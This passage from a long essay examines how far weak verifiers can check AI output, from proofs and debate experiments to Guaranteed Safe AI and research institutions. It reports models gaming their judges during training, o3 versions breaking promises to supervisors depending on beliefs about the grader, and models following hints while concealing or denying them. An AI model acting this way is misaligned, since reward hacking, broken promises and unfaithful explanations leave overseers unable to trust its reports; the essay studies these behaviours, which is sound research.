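| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. Debate moved people toward the truth, but a single judge was right 57.6% of the time and a coin flip would be right half the time, so one judge's verdict isn't much reason to trust an answer. The weighted vote did better, though adding more judges didn't significantly help the language models. When panels of similar judges discussed the question, minorities with the right answer switched more often than minorities with the wrong answer. Diverse panels had the opposite pattern. As with proof checkers, a second judge helps most when it doesn't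 make the same mistakes as the first.

### When acceptance becomes the goal

In most of these experiments, the strong model wasn't trained on the judge's verdicts. But an obvious use for a verifier that takes little compute to run is to supply rewards in training, which would constantly push the prover towards outputs that the verifier misjudges in its favor.

Kirchner and colleagues tried the simplest form of this, rewarding a prover only for the verifier's score. In the early rounds, the prover's accuracy eventually fell below 20%. Retraining the verifier on the resulting wrong solutions generally delayed the collapse, but contractors were no better at judging solutions from later rounds, at least in the flawed pilot study.

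*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test at Google DeepMind with stronger models and harder math problems. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems, and the model in training soon overtook it. When that model learned from the judge's verdicts alone, its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had found ways to win the judge's approval that had nothing to do with the mathematics. This moved it toward the second row of the opening table.

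They then trained the same model to also play a critic, and rewarded the critic when the judge rejected a solution. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and accuracy didn't collapse after its peak. That peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without the critic. Training directly on the known answers reached 77.3%. The stability matters more in practice than the higher peak, because developers who don't have the answers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall and training should stop.

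The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words, which kept the contest balanced but left less room to explain a subtle error. They think models trained through debate will probably exploit the judge unless someone restricts them. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues the same year, accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

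In another test, Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the solver ended up about as accurate as one without it. The judge mostly rewarded right answers at that stage, so the pressure to be accepted moved the solver toward them, but that pressure favors wrong answers once they are easier to get accepted.

Training may also affect what a model tries to do in general. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. A model that tries to please its *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers, normally behaves the same way as one that tries to do what its developers want, so the two are hard to tell apart. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each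 version on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned that the grader rewards honesty and that the leadership wants the task finished. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often each one broke the promise.

| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
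|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. The researchers found a similar trend for harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, although the evidence of an increase was mixed on some of the coding tests. In a different model, extra training that rewarded cheating on tests raised the average effect of the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. These results come from only a few models, and the o3 versions were not finished products.

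A kernel's acceptance of proofs remains mostly reliable even when a prover is trained to get it. The prover has to learn to write valid proofs unless it finds a bug in the kernel or a way to change the statement, and its goals don't affect whether a particular proof is valid. Acceptance by a small language model is weaker evidence after such training, because the error rates measured beforehand no longer apply and the prover may have become more likely to aim for acceptance instead of the truth. A good record with the verifier is then little evidence of how the prover will behave when no verifier is present, or when it can detect that the verifier is wrong.

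Developers could keep one verifier out of training and use it only to measure how often wrong answers pass afterward. This would stop working if they used its scores to choose between models, because the verifier would then become a training target too. It would also have to make different mistakes from the verifier used in training, and two similar language models may make the same ones. Even then, someone has to know which answers are wrong. Kenton and colleagues could see accuracy falling while rewards rose only because their math problems had known answers.

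## Reasoning about the world, where premises need evidence

The math problems in those experiments came with answer keys. People also ask AI systems whether a drug will help, whether a plan will work and whether a machine is safe. Reasoning about these questions starts from premises that somebody has to check by observation, so the feasibility premise is much harder to defend here than in mathematics.

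### Fetzer's argument about running programs

Computer scientists argued about this in the 1980s as it applied to their own machines. Tony Hoare had written in 1969 that people can in principle deduce from a program's text all the consequences of running it. The philosopher James Fetzer argued from two premises that this was impossible.

1. A proof gives certainty only about abstract objects, such as algorithms.
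2. A running program is a physical process, and people can learn how a physical process will behave only from experience, which never gives certainty.
3. A proof therefore can't guarantee how a running program will behave.

Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, called a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance by proof "not even a theoretical possibility". Suppose someone proves that a program adds correctly. The program computes 2 + 2 and stores the answer, 4, as 100 in binary. If a stray particle then flips the middle digit, the memory holds 110 and the computer prints 6. The proof is still valid, but the machine no longer matches the abstract computer that the proof is about.

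Ten researchers called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in a letter to the journal, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), and denied that anyone in the field had promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer replied that Hoare had, but that depends on how one reads Hoare. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, quoted Hoare's sentence without the words "in any given environment", and the mathematician Richard Dudley pointed out the omission in a letter. With those words, Hoare may have meant only that the consequences follow if the machine and its other software behave as described. Fetzer accepted that people can verify physical systems in this conditional way, but insisted that the result is never conclusive.

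Other critics thought the gap between proof and machine was too small to matter. Bevier, Smith and Young observed that a physical logic gate nearly always behaves like its mathematical counterpart. They argued that anyone who denies a useful connection between the two would have to reject physics as well. Barwise agreed that program verification is ordinary applied mathematics, and thought that models of computers fit real computers better than most scientific models fit what they describe. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, points out that a specification can be a statement that is true whatever happens, such as "the program either stops or doesn't", and one step of logic then proves that every real program meets it. This refutes Fetzer's claim as worded, but the resulting guarantee is worthless.

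A proof about a physical system still depends on a model, and people need evidence that the model fits. This is often a minor qualification for computer hardware. Barwise thought it was a serious one for systems such as air traffic control, where the model has to include the surroundings and the users, with their beliefs and habits. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replies that the argument works only against someone who wants to abandon testing. For example, the developers of seL4, the verified operating system kernel, still test its speed and whether its interface is what they intended.

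Lean runs on physical machines too, so a skeptic could raise Fetzer's objection against any theorem that Lean has checked. But a hardware fault would affect only whether the check was done properly, and people can repeat the check on other machines. If the conclusion is about a power station, repeating the check on more machines provides no evidence that the power station matches the model.

### Ten premises at 95 percent

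Suppose an AI system argues that a shipment of vaccine will reach a clinic in usable condition. The argument has ten premises, including that the plane will leave on time, that the truck's refrigerator will work, and that the clinic's generator has fuel. The conclusion follows from the ten premises. Someone could write the argument in Lean, with the premises as axioms, and Lean's kernel would accept it.

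If the ten premises are independent and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The vaccine might still arrive safely if one premise is false, so the argument shows only that the chance of safe arrival is at least about 60%.

| Number of premises | Each 95% likely | Each 99% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |

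The conclusion's guaranteed minimum probability also depends on whether the premises are independent. If at most one of the ten premises can fail at a time, the minimum drops to 50%. If they all fail together, because one storm would cause every problem, it rises to 95%. Independent premises would each have to be about 99.5% likely to guarantee that the conclusion is at least 95% likely.

The kernel would accept the same argument even if the generator were empty. Lean can list the axioms, so people know what to investigate, but the list doesn't include how likely each one is to be true. Mathematical proofs mostly avoid this problem. The Riemann hypothesis proof was originally over 17 million lines long, but it relies on only three axioms, and valid steps add no uncertainty.

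The problem gets worse when an AI system tries many arguments and submits the most convincing one. This tends to select premises that seem more likely than they are, so a reader's estimate of 95% for each may already be too high.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes extending proof checking to what AI systems do in the world. The approach has three parts and doesn't require anyone to understand the AI system itself. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability of harm under that model.

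For example, suppose an AI system controls the heater in a water tank that is now at 40°C. The specification is that the water must never exceed 50°C. In the world model, the heater warms the water by between 1 and 3 degrees a minute, and the water doesn't get warmer when the heater is off. If the AI system proposes three minutes of heating, the verifier calculates that the water can reach at most 49°C and accepts. It rejects four minutes, because the water could reach 52°C, although it might reach only 44°C. Now suppose the real heater can warm the water by 4 degrees a minute. Three minutes of heating could then take the water to 52°C, even though the proof that it would stay within the limit is still valid, because the proof assumes the world model's maximum of 3 degrees a minute.

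Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone can't provide enough assurance for powerful systems. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. A system could also recognize when it is being tested and behave well only then. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that world models will be imperfect and want the safety guarantee to allow for it. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for 100 steps has at least a 90% chance of being safe in reality. For 1,000 steps, that minimum falls to 37%.

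Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that the resulting proofs apply only to simplified descriptions of the world. NASA had a guarantee that Perseverance's onboard software would run correctly, but not that the spacecraft would land safely on Mars. Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, answers that a world model has to be *sound*, meaning that everything it implies is true, but doesn't have to be exact. For example, a model that predicts the heater will add 1 to 3 degrees is sound if the heater adds 2.

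The dispute is then about whether people can find ranges that are both sound and narrow enough to use. A range of 0 to 20 degrees a minute would almost certainly be sound, but it is so wide that the verifier would reject even one minute of heating. One critic who commented on Ammann's post called it "risible" to claim that useful sound models are feasible. They obviously are for a water tank, and Ammann thinks they are for electrical grids and supply chains as well. Ammann doesn't think the approach is promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals will do.

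Ammann also wants a monitor that compares the real system with the model and switches to a cautious backup if they disagree. The guarantee depends on the model, and the monitor tests the model, which answers the same critic's objection that a real guarantee would make a monitor pointless. If the water warmed by 4 degrees in the first minute, the monitor could turn the heater off at 44°C. With a backup like this, the verifier only has to show that the system will stay, for the next few steps, in a state from which the backup can recover. This works well for a heater, but a monitor can't undo a harm that happens all at once.

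Biology is a harder case. Ammann suggests guaranteeing that a virus won't infect people by modeling how each of its proteins interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells. If none of these interactions could let the virus in, the virus is safe. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, since they have to enter cells too. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said that such proposals require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. AI may shorten that greatly, but only by making discoveries about cells, which a proof checker can't do.

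People are also part of the world that the model has to describe. The proposal is meant for AI systems capable enough to manipulate the people they talk to. Another commenter on the same post asked how anyone could write a sound model of human psychology. Ammann's approach limits what such a system can communicate. If the verifier requires a proof that a problem has exactly one acceptable solution, the system can only give that solution or decline to answer, so it can't hide a message in its choice of solution. This prevents one form of manipulation, but few practical problems have only one acceptable solution.

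Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on these ideas through a program that Dalrymple started and Ammann now directs. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the agency stopped looking for a team to develop specialized AI systems for the program because it expected general-purpose models to gain the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann reports in the program's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), that £18 million went to software tools for modeling and verification instead. The original program also aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind such a verifier, but Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely.

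The agency also canceled a second round of projects on physical systems, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, though the first round will finish. One first-round team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. The program now focuses mainly on cybersecurity. In 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems.

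ARIA attributed its decision to the speed of AI progress, so the decision isn't evidence that world models of physical systems can't work. But it does move the program toward software, where exact specifications are easiest to write. Extending proof checking to the physical world is still mostly a proposal.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

AI systems that give advice usually give reasons too. Those reasons can form a valid argument even if the system reached its answer another way. Researchers call stated reasoning *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer.

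Faithfulness hardly matters for a theorem, because a complete proof contains everything needed to establish it. The theorem is just as true if the prover found the proof by luck or by a method it hides.

Faithfulness matters more when a checker can verify less, and advice almost never comes with a complete argument. Suppose an AI adviser recommends one of two pension funds because it has lower fees, a longer history and more diverse investments. The client can check all three reasons, but is also relying on the adviser to have looked for reasons against the fund. If the adviser actually chose it because the fund's owner pays the adviser's developer, the three reasons are still true, but they are much weaker evidence that the fund is the better choice. Similarly, someone who approves an AI system's plan needs to know what the system will do if circumstances change, and that depends on its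 actual reasons.

A common way to test faithfulness is to plant a hint. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave multiple-choice questions to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer when given the hint, the hint had probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The rate was often below 20%, which is the figure *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites.

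Chen and colleagues also trained models in six settings where following hints to wrong answers earned rewards. The models learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in five of the settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier cases in which a model denied seeing any hint while using one. *Opening the Black Box* (2026) notes that models given an answer often invent a derivation to support it.

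Models can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted anything in the prompt. In 2025, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models yes-or-no questions comparing two things, such as whether one river is longer than another, and then asked again with the two swapped. A model that answers yes both times has contradicted itself, but it may give a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o mini showed this bias in 13% of the pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with chain of thought on, in only 0.04%. So the same model can do very well on one test of faithfulness and badly on another.

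More hopefully, two 2025 studies cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. A model can follow a hint without working anything out, but it can't easily plan a complicated project that way. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* tests this dependence by putting mistakes into a model's reasoning. If someone changes 6 × 7 = 42 to 6 × 7 = 48 and the final answer changes to match, the model was relying on that line. If the answer doesn't change, the model may not have used the line, or it may have silently corrected the mistake, which *Opening the Black Box* reports models sometimes do.

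*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, describes another test, which requires no access to the reasoning while the model is writing it. The tester changes whichever factor the model cited as decisive. If a model's stated reason for rejecting a loan application was low income, the tester can raise the income and ask again. Almost anyone could run this check, so it suits a weak verifier. But it covers only the factors the model mentioned, and a model that detected the test could act consistently only during the test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that even the experiments designed to have a known right answer about faithfulness are tied to particular tasks, so their results may not apply to other tasks.

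### When the check is an experiment

In the empirical sciences, the verifier of a hypothesis is often an experiment. A laboratory can be a weak verifier in the checkability standard's sense, because it can test ideas that nobody there could have come up with. But testing an idea may take far longer than finding it. An AI system can suggest in seconds that a compound makes mice live longer, but the experiment to check this may take three years.

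If AI makes ideas much quicker to produce while experiments stay slow, untested hypotheses pile up. Suppose a laboratory can test 10 hypotheses a year, and its scientists used to think of about 10. If an AI system now gives them 100 promising ones a year, the backlog grows by 90 every year. This is the reverse of factoring, where finding the answer is slow and checking it is quick. In ARIA's revised plan, Ammann writes that AI systems already write software faster than people can check it, and expects the gap to become equally pressing in a growing number of scientific fields.

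Experiments can also give wrong results and, as with a fallible language model, the value of a positive result depends on how many of the ideas tested were right. If 20 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, and an experiment confirms 80% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones, 49 of the 65 it confirms will be false. Repeating the experiment on those 65 would remove most of the false ones, but would take more laboratory time. AI could help by choosing better hypotheses to test, but people would then be relying on its judgment before anything had been checked.

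### Which claims a weak verifier can check

How much of an argument a weak verifier can check depends on how much of it is reasoning steps and how much is premises about the world or values.

| Kind of claim | How far a weak verifier can check it | What it can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | Fully, in a formal language | Every step | Whether the statement is the intended one |
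| Program | Fully against a specification, partly in use | That the code meets the specification | Hardware, surroundings and users' needs |
| Medical advice | Partly | Doses, known drug interactions, citations | The diagnosis and the effect on this patient |
| Policy argument | Partly, often only in small part | Arithmetic, quotations, legal references | How people will respond, and whose interests count for more |
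| Forecast | Hardly at all beforehand, usually easily afterward | Whether the probabilities are consistent | Whether the event will happen |
| Moral argument | Hardly at all | Whether the conclusion follows | The moral premises |

Medical advice mixes steps that anyone can check with premises that need evidence. If a child weighs 20 kilograms and the dose is 15 milligrams per kilogram, anyone can check that the child should get 300 milligrams. A program can check the drug against a list of the child's other medicines. Neither check helps if the diagnosis is wrong. A large trial can show that the treatment works for most patients, but not that it will work for this child.

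In policy arguments, the steps that are easy to check often matter least. An AI system might argue that a £10 charge on the 50,000 cars that enter a city each day would raise £500,000 a day. The multiplication is correct, but the charge would keep some drivers away. Estimating how many requires evidence from other cities, which may differ from this one. People who agreed on that estimate could still disagree about whether the charge is fair to those who can't afford it.

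Forecasts are unusual because they may be impossible to check today but easy to check next week. Someone who said that each of 100 events was 90% likely, and saw only 70 of them happen, was overconfident. This kind of scoring is reliable and hard to dispute, but it measures past forecasts and can't certify the next one. It also works poorly for rare disasters, which people most want to foresee, because there are too few of them to score.

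A checker can do the least for moral arguments. It can confirm that a conclusion follows from the premises, or find two principles that contradict each other. But a counterexample to a moral principle is harder to check than Heawood's counterexample to Kempe's method, a map that anyone with colored pencils could check. If lying is always wrong, it is wrong to lie to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding. Many people take that as a reason to reject the principle, but it persuades only those who already think the lie is permissible. Immanuel Kant, who considered almost exactly this case, held that it would still be wrong to lie.

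## Institutions that a checker cannot replace

A weak verifier can check theorems more completely than any other kind of claim, but even with a kernel to check the proof, people have to decide which statement to prove, repeat the check on another machine, correct mistakes, explain the argument and answer for the result. Someone also has to notice when these people have a stake in the outcome.

| Job | Who mostly does it now | How much of it software could do |
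|---|---|---|
| Fixing and vetting statements | Library reviewers, prize committees, a few specialists | It can find many mistakes but can't decide what people meant |
| Repeating checks | Volunteers | Nearly all |
| Recording and correcting errors | Authors, journals, library maintainers | Most of the searching and some of the repairs |
| Explaining results | Mathematicians who choose to | Drafts, which people still have to understand |
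| Bearing responsibility | Human authors, manufacturers | None |
| Managing conflicts of interest | Hardly anyone | Little, beyond making checks easy to repeat |

### Choosing the statement

Mathlib's reviewers probably do this job most thoroughly. According to Lean Community's *Mathlib's values*, experts in the relevant area of mathematics and experts in Lean both review new code, so that users can trust its definitions and theorems to mean what a mathematician would expect. Each group can miss things that the other would notice. For example, 3 − 5 is 0 for natural numbers in Lean, so the claim "if a − b = 0, then a = b" is false. A mathematician new to Lean might miss this, while a Lean expert would see it but might not know whether a theorem in an unfamiliar field needs negative numbers.

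This kind of review takes time. Asher (2026) notes in *Formalize everything, now!* that hundreds of mathematicians spent seven years building Mathlib. AI systems now write larger collections of Lean code in days or weeks.

People have also started to publish formal statements without proofs. *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* (Alonso, 2026) lists two such projects. Formal Conjectures, which Google DeepMind set up in August 2025, states open problems in Lean, and the Annals Challenge states theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*. Collections like these can supply the statements that comparator needs from someone other than the prover. Anyone can inspect them, but very few people may read an obscure conjecture, and a mistake in it may go unnoticed until an AI system finds a suspiciously short proof.

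AI systems can do some of the reviewing too. In Tau Ceti, the library that contains the statement of Axiom's classification theorem, people write roadmaps of what to formalize, and AI agents write and review all the code. People also instruct the reviewers to look for mistranslations and for statements that are true only because they have no content. Contributors can run the same review privately and revise their code until it passes. This should remove many honest mistakes, but a language model's approval is less reliable when contributors can keep trying until they get it. The project's organizers call AI-written definitions "a priori, untrustworthy" and expect trust to come mainly from later work that uses them.

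A problem statement can disappoint experts even when experts wrote it carefully, as the Clay Mathematics Institute's wording of the Navier-Stokes problem did. Scientific American reported that many experts had imagined a problem without the outside force that OpenAI's method relies on. Under the institute's rules, the institute decides whether a solution answers the question.

### Repeating checks and correcting errors

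Volunteers repeat the check quickly and well when a result is famous, as Sutherland and others did for the Riemann proof. But nobody has a duty to do this for less famous theorems, and Xena reports that nobody had done it systematically for OpenAI's October release.

Most of this work is mechanical, so it lacks computers and people to run them more than it lacks expertise. Asher reports that running comparator on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes 15 hours and up to 300 gigabytes of memory. A university with a few large machines could offer such checks to everyone. The results would also need to be stored permanently. In August 2026 Kim Morrison, who helps develop Lean, launched Palomar, a registry of Lean-verified mathematics. Palomar projects that build on the Tau Ceti library must name a fixed version of it, so that later readers can rebuild the same code.

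Correcting errors is harder to automate. Suppose a library's definition of a prime number wrongly allowed 1. Once someone fixed the definition, recompiling the library would reveal every proof that no longer worked. But a proof that there are infinitely many primes could pass before and after the fix. The theorem's meaning would have changed slightly, and the people who use it would get no error message about the change.

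Mathlib's maintainers promise to keep accepted code working indefinitely, so users know whom to tell about a problem. A company that publishes an enormous proof and moves on may make no such promise. Journals are supposed to correct the papers they publish, but Kapranov and Voevodsky's false theorem stood for more than twenty years without a retraction.

### What the Clay Institute waits for

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of seven problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, and few institutions have stricter rules for accepting a proof. Under its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, which date from 2018, it can award a prize only if four conditions hold:

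1. A refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute, or another outlet that the institute approves, has published the solution.
2. At least two years have passed since then.
3. Mathematicians around the world generally accept the solution.
4. The solution answers the questions in the official description of the problem.

The institute may then appoint a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the field, to examine the solution in detail. If a journal published the Riemann proof in January 2027, the institute could award a prize in January 2029 at the earliest.

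Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture passed peer review without convincing most experts, which shows why the institute asks for general acceptance as well as publication. But if several independent checkers have accepted a proof, two more years of scrutiny would add little confidence that the theorem is true. The institute can relax its requirements for the journal if experts advise that a published solution is likely to be correct, and a Lean check would be a strong basis for that advice. The rules have no similar exception to the two-year wait, although the institute is free to change them.

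The Clay Mathematics Institute has shown no sign of wanting to. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated December 4, praises the Riemann announcement but says that the path to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. It acknowledges that formal verification was much less developed when the institute wrote the rules, but says that their principles still hold and concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

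Mathematicians accepted the Riemann proof before anyone understood it, so acceptance no longer always depends on understanding. The rules list publications, conferences and awards as evidence of acceptance, and a proof that nobody can explain could have all three. If the institute wants understanding, its committee may have to test for it separately, perhaps by asking whether specialists can present the proof and answer questions about it.

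Prizes could also encourage people to explain proofs. The institute can share a prize with someone whose earlier ideas were crucial to a solution. This could matter for the Navier-Stokes problem, because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster insists that the key ideas came from Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba. The institute's rules don't mention people who explain a solution afterward, though it has a separate award for dissemination. If AI systems find the proofs, explaining them may become the hardest part of people's work and the part that most needs a reward.

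The process is also less open than a machine check. The institute normally keeps its deliberations confidential for fifty years and doesn't explain its decisions to the people whose work it evaluates. Nobody can submit a solution to the institute for a prize, so OpenAI couldn't have applied for the Navier-Stokes prize. OpenAI said that it did not intend to claim the prize, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

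### Who answers for a proof

Readers can see from the author's name on a paper whom to ask about a gap and whom to blame for a mistake. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many journals follow, said in 2023 that AI tools can't be authors because they can't take responsibility for a paper. The preprint server arXiv adopted a similar policy that year. Authors may use AI tools, but they answer for everything in the paper.

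This is harder to apply when the author is a company or hasn't understood the proof. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that OpenAI is the author of a paper that mathematicians and AI models produced together. Alpöge put his name to the Riemann proof but said he hadn't mastered large parts of it. He can answer for where the code came from and correct it, but he can't yet explain every step.

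### The VIPER microprocessor

An earlier dispute shows what can happen when nobody has settled what a "proof" covers. In the 1980s, researchers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British defense laboratory, designed the VIPER microprocessor for systems whose failure could kill people. They wanted to show mathematically that the design matched its specification. The argument went through increasingly detailed descriptions of the chip, from what each instruction should do down to the layout of logic gates.

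Avra Cohn of Cambridge University used the proof assistant HOL to prove that the top two descriptions agreed, and did part of the next step. For the lowest level, the laboratory relied on a simulation method it called "intelligent exhaustion". Cohn warned that a proof about models of a chip is not a proof about the chip itself, but publicity for VIPER described it as having a proof of correctness. Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt then reviewed the work for NASA and concluded that no formal proof connected the specification to the gates.

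In 1987 the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and two colleagues predicted a lawsuit about the nature of mathematical proof. In 1991 Charter Technologies, a small company that had licensed VIPER, sued the Ministry of Defence, alleging among other things that the ministry had misrepresented the proof. Charter went out of business before the case reached court, so no judge ruled on what "proof" meant. MacKenzie tells the story in his 2001 book *Mechanizing Proof*.

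Some of VIPER's critics would have counted only a complete formal proof as a proof. The software engineer Martyn Thomas replied that by this standard most of mathematics is unproved, and that engineers can reasonably rely on the less formal arguments that mathematicians use. Thomas is right about the ordinary meaning of "proof", but buyers needed to know which parts of the argument a machine had checked. The statement "the proof is checked in Lean" can mislead in the same way if the code proves only a corollary.

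Regulators have dealt with the problem by setting detailed requirements. In 1991 the Ministry of Defence issued an interim standard for safety-critical software, 00-55, which distinguished formal proof from "rigorous argument" of the kind found in mathematics journals. It also called for an independent safety auditor. Under DO-178C, the 2011 standard for aircraft software, the most critical programs must meet 71 objectives, and someone other than the developer must verify 30 of them. A 2011 supplement, DO-333, lets formal proofs replace some testing, but the developer must justify the method, list its assumptions and still run tests on the real hardware. If the developer relies on a tool's output without checking it, they may also have to provide evidence that the tool is reliable.

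Requirements like these would be excessive for a theorem about prime numbers, but they suit software that flies an aircraft, whoever wrote it. An AI system could prepare much of the documentation, but a person or company still has to sign it, because the AI couldn't pay damages or lose a license after a crash.

### The Leiden Declaration

In June 2026 sixteen mathematicians, historians and other researchers published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

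Alper and colleagues ask authors to disclose the tools they use, credit earlier work properly and take sole responsibility for the correctness of their papers. They also want authors to supply formal proofs where feasible and to give credit only to people, not AI systems. They ask professional societies to insist on peer-reviewed publication, and suggest requiring a human description of the central arguments in an AI-assisted proof. They want governments to regulate AI companies and pay for public computing, and they want companies that work with mathematicians to meet at least the standards mathematicians expect of one another.

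De Toffoli and Duede report that many mathematicians think AI companies have ignored these guidelines, especially those on open science and human authorship. They also report complaints that companies announced breakthroughs before the mathematical community had reviewed them. The authorship complaint clearly fits OpenAI's Navier-Stokes paper, but the openness complaint is only partly fair. OpenAI and Alpöge published their Lean code, so outsiders could check the theorems, but nobody outside the companies can examine an unreleased model or repeat the search that found the proof.

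The demand to wait for peer review is also less justified for results that anyone can check in Lean, which takes far less time than refereeing. Waiting makes more sense for questions of credit and significance, since a company has an obvious interest in exaggerating its model's contribution and a Lean check doesn't measure that contribution. The declaration is voluntary, so a company that ignores it loses little except goodwill.

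### When the prover's maker helps with the checking

Anthropic employs Alpöge and lent Buzzard the computer he used to compile the company's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its model Claude also wrote con-leche, one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

Lean has ties to the industry too. A nonprofit develops it, but its chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, works for Amazon, according to Lean's website. In July 2026 Amazon's automated reasoning group announced the largest donation in the nonprofit's history. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Another donor, Harmonic, makes an AI prover called Aristotle. Google DeepMind also builds provers and runs Formal Conjectures, a collection of problems for provers to solve.

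None of this shows that anyone has acted improperly, and the risk seems small for the kernel. Its code is public, and Breitner counts 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public benchmark. To have a false theorem accepted, a company would have to get it past several programs that it doesn't control, on other people's computers.

Conflicts of interest matter more for jobs that depend on judgment. Tau Ceti's organizers intend large contributors to pay for the AI reviews, possibly by running them on the contributors' own models. A company could then supply both the AI that writes a definition and the AI that reviews it. Even if the company is honest, the two models may make the same mistakes. Donors might also influence which problems in Lean its developers fix first.

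Organizations that test AI systems face similar conflicts, and some have written rules for them. Under its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, the nonprofit Transluce refuses money that would give a funder control over its findings and discloses whether a developer paid for an evaluation. It reports that in 2025, 6% of its revenue came from the personal wealth of OpenAI employees and 32% from that of Anthropic employees. These are large shares, but readers can take them into account. The groups that maintain checkers and libraries could publish similar figures. They could also require at least one check of a company's proof to use a machine and a checker that the company didn't supply.

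### A limit on submissions

Most of these jobs take expert time, and AI has made it much easier to produce work for experts to review. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions brought almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators, about two for every nine papers.

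On October 1, arXiv began limiting each person to two submissions a month and three active ones at a time, with rejected papers counting toward the total, according to Avasthi (2026). Avasthi objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time moderators have. Avasthi also sees no reason to treat work as less legitimate when someone uses AI to get results in days, because that person still chooses the questions and judges the answers.

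The objection is reasonable because the limit ignores quality. It stops a researcher from submitting a third good paper but allows two bad ones. Boboris calls the policy a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. Total submissions hadn't fallen by the end of its first month. According to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), arXiv received 42,000 papers in October, about 4% more than in September, though the number might have been higher without the limit.

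The moderators decide whether a paper belongs on the server, not whether its proofs are correct, so a Lean certificate wouldn't solve their problem. An AI system could produce a million correct theorems that don't belong there. A limit on submissions can also send work elsewhere. At two a month, one submitter would need thirty years to post OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, but OpenAI put them in its own online repository.

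### How quickly to formalize mathematics

The same shortage of expert time has caused a dispute about building formal libraries. Avigad and colleagues, seven leading members of the Lean and Mathlib communities, want people to formalize nearly all of mathematics, but carefully. According to Alonso's summary, they think most of it could be done within three years.

They list ten conditions for a formal library. It should build on human-managed libraries such as Mathlib, cover its subjects thoroughly, and state theorems generally to avoid duplication. Its managers should review additions in public, release the code freely, keep it compatible with every version of Lean, and remain willing to change it. They should also document the code, link it to the existing literature, and enforce standards from the start, because they may never fix bad code later. To support such work, Avigad and colleagues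 propose a nonprofit platform that leaves mathematicians in control of the tools.

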